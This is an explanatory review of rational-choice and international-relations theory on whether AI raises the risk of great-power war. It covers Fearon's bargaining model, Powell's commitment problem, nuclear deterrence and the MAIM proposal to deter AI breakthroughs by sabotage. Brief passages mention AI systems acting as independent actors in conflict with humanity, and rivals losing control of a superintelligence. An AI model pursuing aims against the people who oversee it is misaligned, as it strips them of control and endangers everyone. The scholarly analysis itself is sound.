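# Rational-choice and international-relations theory on AI and great-power conflict

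## The rationalist account of war, and the AI capabilities at issue

The rationalist theory of war in international relations explains war as a failure of bargaining between states. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so two governments that could foresee the likely result of a war would each do better to agree on something close to that result without fighting. Scholars in this tradition ask what stopped them from agreeing. Some now also ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes war between great powers more likely, how it changes what governments can credibly tell each other in a crisis, and whether racing to build it serves a state's interest. They also draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on deterrence theory, the study of how threats can persuade a rival not to act.

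Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe the older view that bargaining theory displaced. In that view, a state went to war because it wanted something, such as territory or prestige, and expected the gains to exceed the losses, so historians explained a war by finding the motive. But motives for war are common, and most pairs of states, even those with a real quarrel, never fight. Bargaining theorists treat a conflict of interest as necessary for war but not sufficient. Lake and Wan conclude, perhaps a little too confidently, that the theory has replaced the older view because widely used textbooks now include it. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, an introduction for military readers, reports that many scholars and policymakers still do not accept the model, and that they disagree over whether it can explain the American escalation in Vietnam.

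### The bargaining range

The standard statement of the theory is *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon made a largely arithmetic argument against the common belief that two rational states sometimes face a deadlock in which no peaceful settlement suits both.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will refuse any share below 50, and B will refuse any share below 30, so A can get at most 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. These splits make up the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs of war.

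In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range exists as long as war costs something. A change in *p* moves the range without changing its width. For example, if A's chance of winning rises to 0.8 and both sides know it, the range shifts to 70–90. Power therefore affects who gets the better deal but not the probability of war, a point Lake and Wan stress. In this model, a new technology that makes one state stronger does not cause war if both states can see how much stronger it makes that state and expect the balance to remain stable.

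In Fearon's formulation, the costs of war are relative to the value of what the states are fighting over, so higher stakes shrink the bargaining range as a share of the prize. If the prize in the example were worth 1,000 and the costs stayed at 10 each, the range would run from 590 to 610, or 2 percent of the prize instead of 20 percent. A deal would still be possible, but a small error in estimating the odds would be enough to miss it.

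Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling, meaning that they like half the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the prize is divisible. Fearon doubts that truly indivisible prizes are common, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other matters, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. In principle the two candidates could have alternated, but convention and domestic politics ruled that out. Fearon thinks such obstacles usually explain why an issue looks indivisible.

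### Private information

If there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, rational states must sometimes fail to find it. One reason is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, meaning their willingness to bear losses and risks to get their way. A state may gain by misrepresenting this information to its rival.

Suppose that A's true chance of winning is 0.8, perhaps because it has a weapon that B has never seen. War is now worth 70 to A, so A will accept no less. B still believes the chance is 0.6, so it expects A to accept any share between 50 and 70, and offers 55. A refuses and fights. On average, the war leaves A with 70 and B with 10. A settlement at 75 would have given A 5 more and B 15 more.

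A could tell B how strong it is, but B has no reason to believe it. If B gave 75 to any rival that claimed a 0.8 chance of winning, a rival whose true chance was 0.6 would make the same claim and get 75 instead of 55. The low offer can also be rational. Suppose B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A is strong. Offering 70 guarantees peace and leaves B with 30. Offering 55 leaves B with 45 three times in four and with 10, after a war, the fourth time, for an average of 36.25. B does better by accepting a 25 percent risk of war, and would prefer the low offer unless it put the chance of a strong A above about 43 percent.

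Fearon reverses the roles, so that A makes the demand and B holds the secret, and proves the general version. The state making the demand will ask for enough to create some risk of war, unless its own costs of war are large. Letting the other side make announcements first, with no penalty for bluffing, changes neither the demand nor the risk, because a rival would make whichever announcement brought the softest demand, whatever its secret. He finds this pattern in July 1914, when Russian officials warned Berlin that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

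Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, analyze a similar case and explain how showing strength can avoid war. In their example, a country is equally likely to be strong, with a 3/4 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 1/4 chance. Because a weak country can pretend to be strong, its rival can be sure of peace only by always conceding enough to satisfy a strong one. If war would do little damage, the rival would rather fight. But if countries can prove their strength, the strongest type will want to do so. The next strongest will then want to distinguish itself from those below it, and so on, until rivals assume that any country that offers no proof is weak. Jackson and Morelli give this as one reason countries hold military parades and test nuclear devices in public.

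This remedy fails when revealing a capability makes it less effective. Before the war of 1904, according to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not convince Russia that its troops were good just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

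Fearon himself points out a gap in the evidence for this mechanism. Two fully rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate of their relative power, so any disagreement must come from private information. If that were the usual source of disagreement, leaders who met a stubborn rival should conclude that the rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's resolve. He allows that bounded rationality, people's limited ability to reason through complex problems, may explain more disagreements about power than private information does.

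### Commitment problems

States can also fail to settle when they agree on all the facts. In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. No world government enforces treaties, so a state keeps a promise only while doing so suits it.

The case that matters most for AI is a shift in power. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but its rival knows that it will be able to demand better ones once it is stronger. The rival may then prefer a preventive attack, made now to stop the other state from becoming stronger later. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after the rising state has grown, and need not expect an invasion. Some German leaders thought this way about Russia in 1914, although Fearon judges that the fear made Berlin more willing to run risks and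 did not cause the war alone. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) developed this argument, which has become the main link between the theory of war and worries about an AI race.

Concessions can create the same problem when the thing conceded is a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. A strong advantage to attacking first also creates the problem, because each side then has reason to break any agreement with a surprise attack.

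Jackson and Morelli point out that a war caused by private information can end fairly soon, since fighting reveals who is stronger and the parties can then settle. A war caused by a commitment problem may go on until one side wins or the losses become unbearable. Better intelligence and more openness help with private information, but they don't help a government that understands its rival perfectly and still cannot trust what the rival will want in five years.

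### Signals of resolve

Since statements alone carry little weight, governments look for costly signals, which are actions that a state would not take, or would find harder to take, if it were bluffing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A state ties its hands when it makes going back on its word later damaging to itself or impossible. It sinks costs when it immediately spends resources that it cannot recover, whatever happens next.

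When A has a 0.6 chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 to it, so it will eventually accept B's offer of 55. Suppose A's leader publicly swears never to take less than 65, and retreating would do the leader political damage worth 10. Accepting 55 is now worth only 45, so A will fight. If A had instead spent 10 on an exercise with no military value, accepting would be worth 45 and fighting 40, so A would still accept. The money is gone whether or not A fights, so spending it can only serve as evidence of how much A cares.

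The political penalty in the example is an audience cost, which a leader suffers for backing down in front of a public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which these costs mount as the confrontation goes on, and each side learns from the other's willingness to let them mount. The 1997 model's two main results are that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and that they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

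Leaders sometimes commit themselves in public and then fail to act, which Fearon himself lists as a puzzle. Johnson gives the example of President Obama, who in 2012 called the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line and took no military action when Syrian forces used them a year later. Direct evidence on how officials read signals is more favorable to the theory. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both kinds of signal affected their judgments of resolve. Members judged a signal's credibility largely according to their general outlook on foreign policy, and their military or political experience made little difference.

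In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argues that states can also send costly signals in two other ways. A state can commit itself to future payments that fall due whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign base (installment costs), or incur a cost now that it can later offset by carrying out its threat (reducible costs). In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a threat more believable when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Most real signals combine several mechanisms. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money, improves the odds of winning, and commits the government in front of its public.

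### The security dilemma and three games

Signals of resolve can frighten a rival that had no hostile plans. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the classic account of this problem, which arises because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also seize German colonies and trade. The dilemma is mild when states can survive being cheated, because they can wait and see, and severe when a single mistake could be fatal.

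Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not explain war by itself. Even if one state's arms alarm another, the two still have reason to bargain, so a theorist must say whether private information or a commitment problem prevented a deal. The objection seems logically sound, but Jervis's account of the dilemma is still useful for explaining why states arm and race, which they may do for decades without fighting.

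Three simple games recur in this literature. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, for instance by holding back on a weapon or building it.

In the Stag Hunt, both players like joint cooperation best, but each will defect if it doubts that the other will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Chicken, named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and the worst result for both comes when neither does.

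| Game | Best for a player | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate | Defect alone | Both defect | Cooperate alone |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate alone |
| Chicken | Defect alone | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Both defect |

Much of the policy advice depends on which game is chosen as the model. Reassurance may be enough in a Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it is useless unless something changes the payoffs or the players expect to meet again, in which case a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. Fearon notes that repetition does not help if losing one round means permanent elimination, because an eliminated player cannot punish the cheater.

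### Nuclear deterrence and brinkmanship

Nuclear war is the worst outcome of a conflict between great powers. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, usually because some of its missiles are on submarines or mobile launchers that an attacker cannot find in time. When both sides have this capability, neither can attack without risking its own destruction. That deters a deliberate attack but also makes threats hard to believe, since carrying them out would be suicidal.

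The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Pauly and McDermott, in a 2023 article on the psychology of such crises, retell his image of two climbers chained together at a cliff edge. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the one who cares less about the dispute will give in first. Suppose disaster means a loss of 1,000 for each side. A state that values the stakes at 20 should accept a risk of up to about 2 percent if it expects the rival to yield unless disaster strikes first. A state that values them at 50 should accept nearly 5 percent, so the less resolved side backs down somewhere between those figures.

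Pauly and McDermott think this account leaves out the people who make the decisions. Even after an accident, leaders must decide whether to launch missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and in each case leaders still had to choose a response. Pauly and McDermott think the risk comes largely from what frightened or humiliated leaders might choose. They make an exception for a doomsday machine, a computer system that, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision.

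### Where AI enters

Writers on AI and war have at least three different things in mind, and each bears on a different part of the theory.

States in a crisis can use AI as a weapon or for advice. The states and their dispute stay the same, but an AI system may find targets, break into networks, estimate the enemy's intentions or recommend a response. This can change the odds of winning, the costs of fighting or the accuracy of each side's estimates. It can also leave leaders less time to think, which raises the danger of inadvertent escalation, in which one side makes the conflict worse through steps it did not expect to have that effect.

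AI can also be a prize whose arrival shifts power. The prize is advanced AI, which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work; various authors call it AGI (artificial general intelligence), superintelligence or powerful AI. The first state to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates that a country alone in building superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. A reader who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, arguing that reliably defeating a nuclear second strike is very hard. As a prize, AI mainly creates a commitment problem for bargaining.

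Finally, AI may itself be an actor, with aims that no government gave it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity.

The first of these concerns already has some basis in existing AI. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, alone or in large teams. They often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and produced new results in cryptography, the mathematics that protects communications. They also write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, which is why a sudden jump in capability is a current concern. The best publicly available models are American, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. The leading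 companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

A rival can therefore see only part of what matters. Delaney observes that satellite images allow a fair estimate of a data centre's capacity, but do not show which algorithms run inside it or what the resulting systems can do. Spies may learn some of this. AI also poses a problem for the model that tanks and missiles do not, because a government may not know what its own AI systems can do. Goldstein calls AI capabilities notoriously difficult to measure.

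If A and B share the same uncertainty, neither has private information. If they also reason alike from the same evidence, they should arrive at the same odds, and the bargaining range survives. The danger begins when one learns more than the other. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) model states that choose how much to find out in private, and find that the risk of conflict is highest when learning is moderately costly. When learning costs less than that, states hold more private information, but conflict is less likely. Whether better tests of AI would make war less likely therefore depends partly on how much the tests cost, and on whether the state that runs them can prove the results to its rival.

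## Whether a rival's coming AI lead makes attack rational

Better tests and spying would not prevent a war if they showed a government that its rival was about to pull far ahead. Powell isolated this danger by modeling states that know everything about each other's strength, aims and potential losses from fighting.

Powell had a historical reason for setting uncertainty aside. In the 1930s Britain and France made a series of concessions to Germany while unsure what would satisfy Hitler. The British government then became more confident that it knew what he wanted, and concluded that it would rather fight than grant it. If uncertainty had been the underlying problem, learning more should have led to a settlement.

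### How a shift in power causes war between well-informed states

In Powell's account, two states divide benefits that arrive over time, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can go to war to secure an expected share, but war destroys part of the benefits. The share each could secure by force also changes over time. Peace therefore depends on promises that the rising state will later want to break.

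Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 100 now and another worth 100 later, that a war now decides who gets both, and that either state loses 10 by fighting. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.1. A later war over the second prize would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to the rising state, which will therefore concede at most 20 of that prize. Even if the rising state also gives up the whole first prize, peace is worth at most 120 to the declining state, less than the 130 it expects from war, so it attacks.

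War now is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising state, so the two states together get 180 out of a possible 200. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave the declining state 140 and the rising state 60. That split would require the rising state to hand over the whole first prize and later leave its rival 40 of the second, when it could hold out for all but 20. Both governments can foresee that the rising state would not leave its rival the full 40.

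The same reasoning gives a general rule. Call the total value of the prizes *T*, and what the declining state can secure by fighting now *D*. The rising state can secure *R* by fighting now and *R*′ by fighting later. Peace can give the declining state at most *T* − *R*′, because the rising state will insist on *R*′ once it is strong enough to get it. The declining state therefore attacks if *D* > *T* − *R*′, which is the same as

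*R*′ − *R* > *T* − (*D* + *R*).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 80 − 50 = 30 and the saving is 200 − 180 = 20. Powell's own version also discounts future benefits. He shows that the condition covers surprise attacks and disputes over sources of power, because a state that holds back in those cases can also suffer a large and sudden loss of strength.

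### What restores peace

Changing one number at a time can reverse the decision to attack.

| Change to the example | Attacking now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 − 10 = 130 | 100 + 20 = 120 | Attack |
| War costs the declining state 40 | 140 − 40 = 100 | 100 + 20 = 120 | Peace |
| The shift has only a 50 percent chance of happening | 130 | 100 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 80 = 150 | Peace |
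| The declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.4 | 130 | 100 + 50 = 150 | Peace |

The 80 in the third row is what the rising state would concede if the shift never came, because it would then have a 0.3 chance of winning a later war, which would be worth only 20 to it. With the other numbers unchanged, peace holds if war costs the declining state more than 20, if that state thinks the shift is less than about 83 percent likely, or if it expects its own chance of winning to stay above 0.2.

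An arms race can also keep the peace if it is cheap enough. Suppose the declining state can keep its chance of winning at 0.7 by spending 40 on its own programme. Peace is then worth up to 100 + 80 − 40 = 140, which is better than fighting. If keeping up costs 60, peace is worth at most 120 and the state attacks. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. A state may fight because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

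The example understates the danger in one respect, because it has only two prizes. Handing over all of today's prize is then a large concession, but it would be trivial if there were hundreds. For states that care about the distant future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for war becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 10 percent, a fall of just over 11 percentage points makes attack rational. If it destroys 30 percent, the fall must exceed about 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough to make attack rational.

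That last result, which looks reassuring for nuclear-armed states, assumes that a war fought after the shift would be as destructive as one fought before it. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI is over whether that would still be true.

### Advanced AI as the shift in power

Delaney argues that advanced AI creates an unusually severe commitment problem, and with it a significant risk of war. States keep inconvenient promises partly because breaking them brings sanctions, lost trade and lost allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these penalties, so its earlier promises would not bind it. A rival might accept living beside such a state if it could be sure of keeping its independence and sharing in the new wealth. Since it cannot be sure, it may prefer the risks of an early war.

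In the two-period example, this means the rising state would win a later war with certainty and at no cost. It would then concede nothing, so peace would be worth at most 100 to the declining state. The declining state would attack if war cost it less than 40.

A decisive advantage may also seem impossible for two states to share. Powell shows that this alone would not make war rational, because the states could draw lots with the same odds as war and avoid the losses from fighting. In the example, a draw would be worth 140 to the declining state, 10 more than war. But the loser of the draw would still have a strong reason to fight.

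Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts at about 70 percent the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power. The analysis is mainly about whether states can deter each other by threatening sabotage, but it also gives several reasons why a fearful China might not attack:

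- If the United States moved from automated AI research to superintelligence within weeks, China might not notice in time. If the process took many years, the American lead might never become decisive. The pressure to attack is greatest somewhere in between.
- China might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, although a shortage of computing power could stop it from making full use of them.
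- Attacks on American soil could bring fierce retaliation.
- Near-certain victory can still be expensive, so the United States might gain little by using its advantage against a country with some surviving nuclear weapons.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were less alarmed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the later version's four variables: the kind of shift leaders expect, how well different preventive actions would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

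In the two-period example, a war settles everything, but a real strike on data centres might only delay a rival, or fail. Preserving the old balance in the example raises what the declining state can get later from 20 to 80. If a strike has a 50 percent chance of preserving it, the expected gain is 30, so the strike makes sense only if the expected losses, including those from a possible general war, are less than 30.

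A government that believes conflict is inevitable stops comparing war with peace and asks only whether it would do better to fight now or later.

According to the passages Clark quotes, attack is most likely if leaders believe that advanced AI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a lagging state can hope to catch up. RAND's researchers also recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single strike could achieve much.

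Burdette and Demelash also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that the stronger a state already is, the less its rival has left to offer it. In the example, a state that would win today with probability 0.9 gets 170 from an immediate war. If its rival will have even odds later, peace is worth at most 100 + 60 = 160, so an expected fall of 0.4 in the state's chance of winning is enough to make it attack. The state that started at 0.7 needed a fall of more than 0.5. This effect fades when many more periods follow, so it is probably not the whole explanation. A monopolist might also have better weapons and less retaliation to fear.

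Published opinions differ widely on how likely a preventive war is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette and colleagues at the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues, the leading advocates of deterrence by sabotage, at the high end.

### Fearon's objection: AI does not cancel nuclear deterrence

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays whose contributors disagree about where the danger lies. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the essays. One contributor, James Fearon, whose 1995 article first set out the commitment problem, doubts that AI can produce the shift in power that a preventive war requires.

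Fearon argues that even if AI made one country enormously rich, that country would still be unable to conquer a rival with a secure nuclear force. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so security depended on the size of armies and of the economies behind them. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning a battle. North Korea has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority in almost every other kind of power has not even stopped North Korea's weapons programme.

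To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers the first strike extremely hard to achieve even with superintelligence. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If there were 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 37 percent. The defender can also make the task harder with cheap decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer.

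A cyberattack might disable a rival's command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could disconnect its systems from outside networks more thoroughly and use printed tables of random codes that no amount of intelligence can predict.

Fearon thinks defence is harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and many decoys can accompany them. A state that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon asks why this should be impossible when smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders.

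He concludes that the first country to build advanced AI would not gain a sudden military advantage that would justify panic, a costly race or an attack. In the two-period example, this means a later war would cost the rising state more than assumed. Suppose the declining state keeps enough nuclear weapons to raise that cost from 10 to 60. A later war is then worth only 90 − 60 = 30 to the rising state, despite its 0.9 chance of winning, so it will concede up to 70. Peace is worth up to 170 to the declining state, well above the 130 it could get by attacking. Attacking a nuclear power would also cost the declining state much more than 10.

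Fearon also criticizes how people argue for the opposite view. He compares it to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Each time someone describes a defence, an opponent can imagine an AI that defeats it. If a government disconnects its command system, the AI might brainwash the officers who run it. If smuggled bombs can get past a missile shield, the AI might detect every smuggler. Anyone who assumes AI could have every power that physics permits has no basis for choosing a policy, except perhaps destroying all AI research everywhere at once. Even racing to be first would make little sense, since no one could trust their own leaders with such powers.

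Fearon proposes asking what a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do. It could not travel faster than light, or predict a private coin toss that decides where a general will attack. Nor could it predict whether a particular war will break out several years from now, because too much necessary information is unavailable. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. This seems a better way to argue than listing imaginable weapons, although it gives only loose limits, as he admits.

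Fearon's argument depends on two conditions. The weaker state's nuclear forces must be well designed to survive an attack, and it must have time to adapt them as AI improves. Some of the remedies are also dangerous. A government that discovered a foreign nuclear bomb in one of its cities, for example, would face a severe crisis. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new risks, and that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to work against a rival that had not yet adapted. He also concedes that the first state to use AI well in battle might seize territory outside a nuclear rival's vital interests, and that better targeting could matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example. He expects the most serious security threats to come from terrorists with biological weapons and from propaganda that destroys trust within societies.

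### Why a false belief could be enough

Fearon's argument can prevent a war only if the governments believe it. In the same collection, Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI will matter more for peace than what it can actually do. The declining state in the example attacks because it expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1. It would attack even if this estimate were wrong, and it might never learn of the error.

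Mueller writes that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a reason to use force and deterrence then fails to stop them. He considers preventive attack the most relevant route to war. Leaders choose between attacking and living with the situation as they see it, so if they expect a bleak enough future, even a reckless war can look acceptable. His example is Japan in 1941, which went to war out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively could feel similarly desperate.

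Patell and Guest also think that fear of American AI could lead to preventive war even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible, but they point out that a rival would have to believe three things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If a government gives each of these an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 51 percent, well below the 83 percent needed in the example. To reach 83 percent, it would have to be about 94 percent sure of each.

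The threshold falls when a government's survival is at stake. Suppose that either the shift or defeat in a war now would bring down the declining state's government, which counts this as a further loss of 100. Attacking is then worth 130 − 0.3 × 100 = 100. Peace is worth at most 180 if the shift does not happen and 20 if it does. The government therefore prefers to attack if it thinks the shift is more likely than not.

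Mueller does not predict that any of this will happen. Rivalry between states is common and war is rare, and he expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious. China might prefer to let the United States build advanced AI first, steal or copy what it needs, and then make better use of it. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company. Mueller worries more about sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations that a government believes it can hide, because the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to remain unknown, and a small attack can still grow into a large war.

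He advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much advanced AI will add to its military power when a nervous rival is listening. He admits that the American government has limited influence here, since AI companies need investors and have strong reasons to exaggerate. He also recommends making AI facilities harder to attack, but if they were protected from every possible strike, the rival would lose an option that might have reassured it.

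Fear of a first strike could be especially dangerous during a crisis. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence and answer that even unjustified fears might make states quick to attack. For example, suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and each believes it would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first. Each then expects 60 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize can give both of them that much.

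Fearon's position is closer to this than it may seem. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which two governments each fear that the other is about to attack. The remaining disagreement is about how much that fear could increase the incentive to strike. If each state in the calculation expected a war to cost it 60, striking first would be worth only 10, and many peaceful divisions would be better for both. Striking first would be tempting again only if a government thought it would also prevent most of the retaliation. Leaders would therefore have to misjudge the strength of the other side's surviving nuclear forces as well as the power of AI.

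### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before advanced AI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, what those rivals intend or what they would fight over. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still learning to live with nuclear weapons. A faster and more open race would shorten this period. Once advanced AI existed, governments could also use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might play out, and so misread each other less often.

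Kreps's argument requires governments and companies to publish enough about test results and computing power for others to follow their progress, without giving away their designs. She acknowledges that this resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which now looks much too slow. If the uncertain period is already nearly over, there is less to gain by hurrying through it.

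Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objects to the speed itself. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies under this much pressure already cut corners on safety and that governments will do the same. He also thinks the usual reasons for expecting deterrence to hold are weaker for AI. The Cold War rivals had many years to develop the idea of mutual destruction, set up talks between their militaries and agree on ways to avoid accidents. An AI lead could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a government that thought it was approaching a point of no return might strike on incomplete information.

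Powell's model partly supports each of them. Kreps is right that a clear, shared picture of the balance removes one cause of war. But that clarity can make a commitment problem worse. In the two-period example, a government that thinks the shift has a 50 percent chance of happening keeps the peace, but it attacks if better information raises its estimate to 90 percent. Britain's experience with Hitler followed a similar course. Clark sees the same dilemma in the RAND study, because explaining the power of advanced AI to political leaders seems obviously right but could make some of them more willing to attack.

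In this model, rapid AI progress is dangerous when one state gains on the other faster than the two can adjust their bargain. If both advance together, even rapid progress need not change the balance between them. Vaynman and Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, expect the major powers to make breakthroughs at nearly the same time and to be quite unsure how long any lead will last. Brundage thinks other states will, by default, not be far behind the United States, because American companies cannot yet stop a capable government from stealing their models. If so, poor security makes a preventive war less likely, though it also gives more governments dangerous systems. A rival with a stolen model would still need enough computing power to run it at scale, and Brundage expects this to be the main limit on how closely others can follow.

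## Deterring an AI breakthrough by threatening sabotage

Fear of a preventive attack by rivals might also deter the leading state from starting a project that could put it far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each great power expects the others to sabotage its bid for AI dominance, so none makes the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which both sides have a second-strike capability.

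### What the proposal involves

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The project they most want to deter is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

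The proposal arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

1. espionage, to learn how far the rival has got
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading the training of a new model
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them
5. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

A state that starts with milder attacks gives its rival a chance to back down. Delaney extends the list of possible attacks to assassinations of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage electronics across the country. In a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM argued that stealing a rival's models can serve the same purpose as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides.

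MAIM is partly a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja say states can already disrupt each other's most advanced projects, which need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a determined state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

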